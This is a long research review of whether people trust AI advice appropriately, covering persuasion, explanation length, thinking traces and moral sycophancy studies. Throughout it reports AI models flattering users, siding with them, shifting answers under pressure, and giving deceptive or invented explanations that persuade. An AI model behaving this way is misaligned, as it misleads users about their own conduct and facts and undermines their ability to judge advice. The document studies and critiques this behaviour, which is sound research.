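The best evidence that content matters comes from politics and charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people held text conversations about UK policies with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changed attitudes by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised about three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

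The models' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from writing more. They averaged 294 words per message, sent almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The limit also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

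This appears to conflict with the footbridge experiment, where an argument added nothing. One difference is that the footbridge dilemma supplies all the facts, so the argument could only repeat a familiar principle. A conversation about policy can tell people many things they didn't know. The expense claim is in between. Another sentence about loyalty may not influence the employee, but she might well reconsider if she learned that her firm had dismissed two people over similar claims.

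She might also reconsider if the model had invented the dismissals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that people's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (r = 0.05). Accurate claims alone explained less of the variation, 75%. If moral advice works the same way, a justification with more factual claims would increase reliance whether or not it was sound. None of the four experiments tested this, because none asked people to resolve a moral dilemma.

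Most of the persuasion also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. But someone who asks for moral advice often has to act within days, and they can't withdraw a report to the firm once they no longer find the argument for it convincing.

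### Accepting a verdict and grasping the reasons

If people follow a bare verdict as readily as a reasoned one, one might ask why a good verdict needs reasons. Philosophers discuss this question under the heading of moral testimony, which means learning moral truths from what others say. People readily believe a physicist about the states of matter, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Sarah McGrath calls this the puzzle of pure moral deference. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, relying on those people should be as sensible as relying on physicists.

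Alison Hills argues that testimony can give someone moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in a similar case. Suppose the employee accepts "talk to her first" on the chatbot's word. A month later, someone whose expenses she approves makes the same kind of remark, and she has only the earlier advice to guide her. If she had understood that waiting is reasonable only while it doesn't breach a duty of her own, she could see that this case is different.

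Other critics argue that deference limits moral growth or is inauthentic. Defenders of deference emphasise results. If an adviser judges better than the employee does, she may harm other people by insisting on thinking for herself. If she knows she is too fond of her friend to be fair, letting someone else decide could be the responsible choice. This defence requires some evidence that the adviser is reliable, and ChatGPT's inconsistent advice in the 2023 study was evidence that it wasn't. Newer models may well be better, but a user can't easily check their record on questions about which reasonable people disagree. Landes and colleagues point out that the adviser's reliability matters less when it gives reasons, because the employee can assess them herself.

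Landes and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people defer to AI advice. That is plausible, but people who receive only a verdict may supply the reasons themselves, which could also explain why a bare verdict persuades about as well as a reasoned one. A follow-up question would help distinguish the two explanations. After reading the advice about the expense claim, with or without its reasons, participants could learn that the firm has found a receipt proving the claim false and that the friend has refused to withdraw it. Those who understood why it made sense to talk to her first should see that the advice no longer applies, while those who merely accepted the verdict would be more likely to repeat it.

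## Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Researchers can most easily tell whether people trust a model too much when the questions have known answers, because they can compare how often the model is right with how often people think it is right. They can't do this for moral advice, so most of the evidence on explanations and misplaced confidence comes from exam questions, trivia and news headlines. Applying that evidence to moral advice is an inference, and some of the moral experiments give reasons to be careful with it.

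### Two gaps between models and their users

The main study is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025. It compares a model's confidence in its answer with a user's confidence in that answer. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns internally to the answer, which users normally don't see. The user's confidence is their estimate, after reading the model's explanation, of the chance that the answer is right.

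The *calibration gap* is about how closely confidence matches accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate an error:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − accuracy in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about employment law and gets 60 right. Users are 90% confident in 50 of the answers, of which 35 (70%) are right, and 70% confident in the other 50, of which 25 (50%) are right. They overestimate accuracy by 20 points in both groups, so their error is 0.20. The model assigns 80% confidence to 40 answers, of which 30 (75%) are right, and 55% confidence to the other 60, of which 30 (50%) are right. Its confidence is 5 points too high in both groups, so its error is 0.05. The calibration gap is the difference, 0.15.

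The *discrimination gap* is about telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often confidence is higher for the right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here is an example with four answers:

| Answer | Model's confidence | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 90% |
| Right | 60% | 75% |
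| Wrong | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong | 40% | 80% |

The model is more confident in the right answer in three of the four pairs, so it scores 0.75. The user is more confident in the right answer in only two, and so scores 0.5, which makes the discrimination gap 0.25.

Someone can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. A user who was 60% confident in each of the 100 answers about employment law would have a calibration error of zero but couldn't tell which answers to believe. Calibrated trust, in the sense of trusting good advice more than bad, depends mostly on discrimination.

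### How far users overestimated the answers

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States for their two main experiments. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from high school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o) answered trivia questions. Each participant read explanations for 40 answers from one model and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence.

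| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

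With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, their calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models. GPT-4o mini had a small calibration gap (0.024).

The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the ones participants saw, so a user who expected its usual performance would have seemed overconfident. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its users had the largest calibration error.

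Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the explanations. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Length and expressions of doubt

In the second experiment, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Users were most confident after long explanations and least confident after bare statements. The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the extra words couldn't make the answer more accurate. They didn't help users spot wrong answers either. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

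Users were also less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure, however long the explanation was. But a model's default explanation may sound assured even when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible, because people like detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also go on to write whatever makes that answer seem likely.

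Users should be better at judging a model's answers if the wording reflects the model's confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649 and calibration error averaged 0.203 across all possible cut-offs, still better than with default explanations. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, since most participants knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

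Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its reasons worse. In one question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. When told to explain why it was unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, though they were stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended with a different answer. For the employee with the expense problem, "I'm not sure you should talk to her first" would be much less useful than "your only evidence is her remark", which gives the reason the advice is uncertain and shows what could change it.

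### Thinking traces and arguments on both sides

A thinking trace or its summary could help users spot a mistake, or it could just make the answer look well considered. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most participants to solve. Each group had 25 participants, and each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1.

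| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full thinking trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They made as many correct judgments as people who saw arguments on both sides. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation. These results don't support the paper's summary, which describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but uninformative and says that only arguments on both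 sides improved people's judgment.

Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, which makes this the most promising way to reduce overreliance in this study. But each percentage in the first two columns is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers could therefore be due to chance.

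People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides and 57% for the full trace. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they were usually sceptical, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

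### What made users more careful

Making users distrust a model in general would not solve the problem. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users relied too much on an AI when their trust was high and rejected more good advice when their trust was low. Users need cues that appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for such cues in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses, some of which included an explanation, clickable sources, or both. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself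 than when it was consistent or absent.

The result for contradictions is less certain than the other result because the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If the effect is real, users would lose one of the signs that help them catch mistakes when newer models write more coherently without becoming more accurate.

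Citing sources doesn't always help either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. It also mentions that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice, may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. The employee could learn from a link to the firm's expenses policy whether she has a duty to report, but not how much that duty should count against the harm to her friend.

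An explanation can also be deliberately misleading. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged trivia or news headlines with the help of an AI. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than both honest explanations and deceptive labels without explanations.

### Explanations read by other models

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked whether explanations that score highly for quality lead to better decisions. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations; no people took part. In the first experiment, the models estimated how far off a computer forecast of a household's weekly electricity use would be, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

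When the judges were wrong, their average confidence rose from 3.46 with only basic information to 3.90 with everything, including a written explanation. Most of the increase came from the data, since confidence was already 3.83 with all the data and no written explanation. Extra information also improved the match between confidence and accuracy. With basic information, the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong (a correlation of −0.31), but with everything, the correlation was close to zero (+0.04). The paper calls this the only positive value, but its table gives +0.05 for judges who had the basic information and the forecasting program's accuracy statistics.

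A second experiment tested the text's effect more directly by sometimes giving the judges an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Having any explanation seems to have made the judges more confident, but the differences are tiny, and the increase from the wrong explanation fell just short of statistical significance.

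The explanations did the clearest harm when the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecast. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. Something similar could happen with human readers, but Lukassen and colleagues accept that only a study with people can show whether it does.

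### Why moral advice may be different

Users often can't check a model's moral advice, just as the participants in these experiments couldn't check its physics answers. It is therefore plausible that long, confident explanations also inflate trust in moral advice, but there are three reasons to doubt it.

People usually have their own moral views, whereas most participants in the factual studies knew little about the questions. A user who already thinks it wrong to report a friend may judge a reply by whether it agrees with her, regardless of its length. Arguments increased reliance in the factual studies, but ChatGPT's advice about the footbridge dilemma was equally influential with or without an argument.

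Expressions of doubt may work differently. In addition to planting flaws in explanations of moral judgments, Park and colleagues varied how confident the explanations sounded. Average trust was 2.56 out of 7 with words such as "might" and 2.70 with words such as "definitely", which was not a statistically significant difference. But the confident wording made readers less likely to report an error (41%, versus 50% with the hedged wording). These percentages seem to include explanations without flaws, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

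It is also unclear what a model's confidence in a moral verdict would measure. Confidence in a trivia answer is the probability that the answer is right, but confidence in a verdict on the expense claim may show only how consistently the model would give that verdict.

Without deciding what the right advice is, researchers can still test whether length alone increases trust. They could show some people the plain reply from the first section and others a version twice as long that makes only the same points. If people trusted the longer version more, the extra trust would be misplaced whatever the employee ought to do.

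### Stand-ins for an answer key

Researchers could use three substitutes for the right answer to a moral question. Each measures a different part of good advice.

**Cases with near-universal agreement.** Suppose the employee's friend has stolen £60,000 from the staff pension fund and offers her a share to keep quiet. Almost everyone would say she should refuse. Researchers could have a chatbot argue for each side and check whether people trust the reply that says "refuse" more. But people already know the answer, so they could pass this test just by trusting whichever reply agrees with them. Researchers would also learn little about cases like the £60 dinner, where people might want advice. Agreement also depends on who is asked, and a majority can be wrong.

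Park and colleagues did something close to this. Their scenarios came from a benchmark whose labels reflect a consensus among annotators, though not near-universal agreement. When the explanation had no planted flaw, readers' average trust was 4.45 if the model's verdict matched the label and 1.97 if it didn't. This gap could mean that readers' trust was well calibrated, or only that they shared the annotators' opinions.

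Researchers could grade replies with rubrics like MoReBench's, then check how often people trust the higher-scoring reply in a pair. This would give a moral version of the discrimination score. Calibration has no equivalent, because a rubric score of 83 doesn't mean the advice has an 83% chance of being right.

The rubrics are disputed, and they favour longer answers, which also tend to make people more confident. People who responded only to length would therefore seem to recognise good advice. The test would reveal little about their ability to do so unless the replies were equally long.

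**Justifications with a planted flaw.** Here the researchers take a sound justification, damage it, and check whether readers notice and trust it less. The verdict can stay the same, so nobody has to decide whether it is right. This was the main method of Park and colleagues, who also report the results separately for verdicts that matched the benchmark's label and verdicts that didn't:

| Explanation | Readers reporting an error: verdict matches | Readers reporting an error: verdict doesn't match | Trust: verdict matches | Trust: verdict doesn't match |
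|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Readers trusted a self-contradictory explanation of a matching verdict (3.10) much more than an explanation that had no planted flaw but supported a non-matching verdict (1.97). The reasoning still affected trust when the verdict matched, with a missing step lowering it by 0.73 points, twice the drop in the overall average. Trust in non-matching verdicts was already so low that a missing step made no difference.

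Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict are less likely to examine the reasoning. The table suggests another interpretation. Readers reported more errors when the verdict didn't match, but they did so even when there was no planted flaw. A contradiction raised the share who reported an error by 51 points when the verdict matched and by 55 when it didn't. For a missing step, the increases were 27 and 21 points. Readers who disliked the verdict seem to have been more suspicious of everything, and about equally good at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. (Some of the 27% may also have been right to object, since an explanation that leads to a bad verdict probably has a bad premise somewhere.)

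The method also has weaknesses. The researchers asked readers about errors before asking about trust, which probably made them more critical than ordinary users. Readers may also fill in a missing step without counting it as a flaw. And a flaw in the reasons doesn't show that the advice is bad. The employee could notice that a reply contradicted itself about how strong the evidence was and still sensibly talk to her friend first.

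Missing steps matter most in practice because they were both the most common error in explanations by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the error readers were least likely to notice. Users could have another model check for them, but how well this works depends on the prompt. When asked a general question about errors, a model found 31% of the missing steps. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the explanations that had none.

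## Moral advice that takes the user's side

A justification can easily leave out the other person's side of a personal dispute. Readers in Park and colleagues' study often overlooked missing steps in stories about strangers, and someone who asks "was I wrong?" also has a motive to overlook that omission. If people trust a reply more because it favours them, they will trust the advice more as it gets worse.

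Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether this happens. They studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image, whether or not it agrees with a stated opinion. *Science* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the October 2025 preprint.

### How often models endorse what users did

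The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o labelled the replies to the first and third sets of messages in the table, and the researchers calculated:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

| What users wrote | Humans' endorsement | Models' average endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | About 86% |
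| 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" whose top comment blamed the poster | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Over 6,000 statements that mention potentially harmful conduct, such as deception | Not measured | 47% |

(The paper says that models endorsed users "47% more" in the first set, which seems to mean 47 percentage points.)

The 86% covers only replies that took a clear stance, which for the median model was 885 of the 3,027. Cheng and colleagues left out replies that gave advice without commenting on what the user had done, but they report that models endorsed users more than humans did under every way of counting.

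Many model replies to questions about personal disputes give no clear verdict. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated questions about minor conflicts, such as whether someone had been wrong in a quarrel with a relative. No model refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often commented on the situation without giving a verdict.

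Ayad and Mitra argue that anyone who asks a model for a moral judgment implicitly treats it as a being with values, and that models encourage this by sounding human. Gemini used "I" or "we" in 84% of its replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in 12%, although GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest for warmth. The study didn't measure whether this affected users' trust. It also used disputes designed to divide opinion, so siding with the user wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake.

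The 51% for the Reddit posts is weaker evidence than it looks. The models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", and the set contained only posters whom the top comment had blamed, so random answers would have scored 50%. To separate a bias towards the user from ordinary error, researchers need to present the same conflict from each side. *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 benchmark by much of the same team, does this and found that models tend to support whichever side the user takes. Random answers would clear both parties in a quarter of conflicts, but the small model in the Google DeepMind experiment sided with both narrators about 45% of the time.

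### One conflict, three replies

Suppose the employee asked two colleagues what to do about the expense claim and named her friend, before saying anything to the friend herself. The friend has found out and won't speak to her. The employee asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. A flattering reply might be:

> You did nothing wrong. You were in a difficult position, and it was natural to turn to people you trust. Everything you told them was true, and she was the one who made the false claim. She's probably angry because she feels guilty, so you can let her come to you.

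A balanced reply might be:

> It was reasonable to want advice, and you aren't to blame for the false claim. But you could have asked without naming her. Two colleagues now know something that could cost her the job, and she had no chance to explain or withdraw the claim first. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell what her silence means. I'd apologise for naming her, but not for objecting to the claim.

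Most of the flattering reply is true. Its faults are that it omits the friend's position and guesses at her motive, and the employee can't check the guess. A third reply could be just as one-sided in the other direction:

> You were wrong. You betrayed a friend's confidence and damaged her reputation. You should be ashamed of how you behaved.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments mostly compared replies like the first with replies like the third.

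### What flattery did to people in a dispute

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. The forum had blamed the poster in all four disputes, but GPT-4o hadn't. Half read GPT-4o's reply, and the other half read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to blame the poster, using a human commenter's arguments.

In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as having excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. They discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how average ratings in the flattering condition differed from those in the critical one.

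| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People who discussed their own conflict with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends on the seven-point scales. Willingness to make amends combined three statements: that they should apologise, do something to improve matters, and change something about themselves. These statements measure intentions, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologised.

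The imagined disputes give the clearer evidence of miscalibrated trust. If the forum was right, participants put more trust in the reply with the worse verdict. Using the forum's verdicts as the standard is open to question, because there were only four disputes and the researchers picked ones where GPT-4o disagreed with the forum.

No such standard existed for participants' own conflicts. The critical model condemned people whatever they told it. Some of them had presumably behaved well, and any of these who trusted the model less were right to do so.

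The first experiment also varied tone, with half of the replies of each kind written as a close friend would write them. The published estimates imply that flattery raised trust in the model's morals by about 0.6 points when the reply was impersonal and by almost nothing when it was friendly. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a model can tell people in a friendly way that they were wrong without losing their trust in its morals.

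### What the experiments leave open

The experiments can't show how people respond to the quality of moral reasoning, because both the verdict and the reasons changed between replies, and nobody graded the replies for soundness. Participants may have trusted the flattering replies for the verdict alone. The nearest thing to evidence about content is an exploratory analysis, which found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often than the critical ones did. Participants didn't seem to notice, since they described the two kinds of reply as "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

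No group saw a balanced reply or went without AI advice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from being told off. People might also trust a balanced reply more than a flattering or scolding one.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, mostly economic ones such as how to invest or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 first. Of the considerations the chatbots raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In an accompanying survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the conversations to move those choices further apart.

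The likely reason is that the remaining 38% told people things they hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbots to make people feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared. As in the studies of long explanations, this version made people surer of their choices than the standard one did but tended to help them less on questions with a correct answer.

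Users rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. This doesn't necessarily contradict the preference for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found. Their participants compared flattery with condemnation, while these users compared the usual amount of flattery with more. People may like a moderate amount best. Participants also had different things at stake. Moral decisions such as giving to a stranger showed the same moderating effect as the other decisions, but none of these moral decisions involved a quarrel in which the participant wanted to be in the right.

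### A ladder of opposing views

A model can also take the user's side by changing its answer when she disagrees. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested how far eight models would shift their answers to 78 moral dilemmas. Each model first answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each number. They then reminded the model of its answer and presented an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, one to six steps away.

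For the original expense problem, 1 could mean "certainly report it" and 7 "certainly talk to her first". If a model answers 5, an argument for 3 is two steps away and an argument for 1 is four. The models closed 30 to 50% of the distance when an argument was at most two steps away, so the argument for 3 would move this model to between 4.0 and 4.4. They closed only 7 to 24% when the argument was at least four steps away, so the argument for 1 would move it to between 4.0 and 4.7.

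Wang and Koch conclude that newer models accommodate views further from their own. They fitted two straight lines to each model's results to find the distance at which the slope changed. That distance was 2.3 steps for Phi-4, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.6 for GPT-4o, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.5 for GPT-5.4 and 4.6 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

That conclusion is less certain than the numbers make it look. The change of slope shows where a model's willingness to yield stops falling quickly, not the most distant view it will accept. At four steps or more, every model gave almost no extra probability to the exact position argued for, and in 157 trials Claude never gave it any. The confidence interval for Claude's turning point (3.4 to 4.4) also includes GPT-4o's. The older group contains small models, so age and capability are hard to separate, and the paper counts Phi-4 among the older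 models in this study but among the newer ones in the next. The results do support the claim that the newer models yielded readily to views about two steps away and hardly at all to distant ones.

### Open-mindedness or flattery

A chatbot is being open-minded when it changes its judgment because the user has given it a reason. If she has only made clear what she wants to hear, changing it is flattery. Suppose the employee replies to the balanced answer that her friend had already told the whole office about the dinner. In that case, naming the friend did little harm, and the chatbot should say so. If the employee writes only that she is sure she did nothing wrong, the chatbot can be gentler, but it shouldn't change its view of what she did.

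The ladder can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers didn't compare strong arguments with weak ones. Their second study comes closer. It gave the models a position without any argument and varied only who supposedly held it, so a model that changed its position couldn't have been responding to a reason. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its actual answer 91% of the time when told the position was its own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. The gap between the rates for positions labeled as the model's own and those labeled as another AI's was 31 to 74 percentage points for the three older models and 5 to 27 for the five newer ones.

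Newer models therefore seem less influenced by whose view it is, which is some evidence of progress. But this evidence comes from ratings on a scale, and Wang and Koch didn't examine the reasons the models would have given for changing their answers.

### Whether recent releases flatter less

The most direct claim of improvement comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rates, which count any approval of the user's conduct, even when it is deserved.

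Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of the others. Some people pushed back with a lot of one-sided detail, which is hard to classify because some of it may be a good reason for Claude to change its mind.

Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. It then had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's answer was steadier and also better justified, because it used evidence the user had overlooked.

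The comparison is limited because the grader was another Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that it can't say how much the new training contributed. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the newer model, Opus 4.7. If some were included because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, Opus 4.7 would look better even if the two were equally sycophantic overall.

Independent evidence doesn't show a general improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model's replies contained more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Among models released from 2024 onwards, this tendency was slightly stronger in newer ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The test covered only single replies, so it doesn't show whether models have become better at withstanding pressure in a long conversation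 about a relationship.

Reasoning models may do better. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that DeepSeek R1 sided with both parties to a conflict less often than models without a thinking step. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports differences between consumer chatbots and the direct connections that researchers normally use, so comparisons between releases need to use the same kind of access.

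Even a real fall in sycophancy could have a drawback. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back may start to criticise users who did nothing wrong. For example, if the employee had asked her colleagues for advice without naming anyone, the right answer would have been that she did nothing wrong. Anthropic's grader checked whether a model was willing to push back and hold its position under challenge, so it could give good marks to a model that criticised blameless users.
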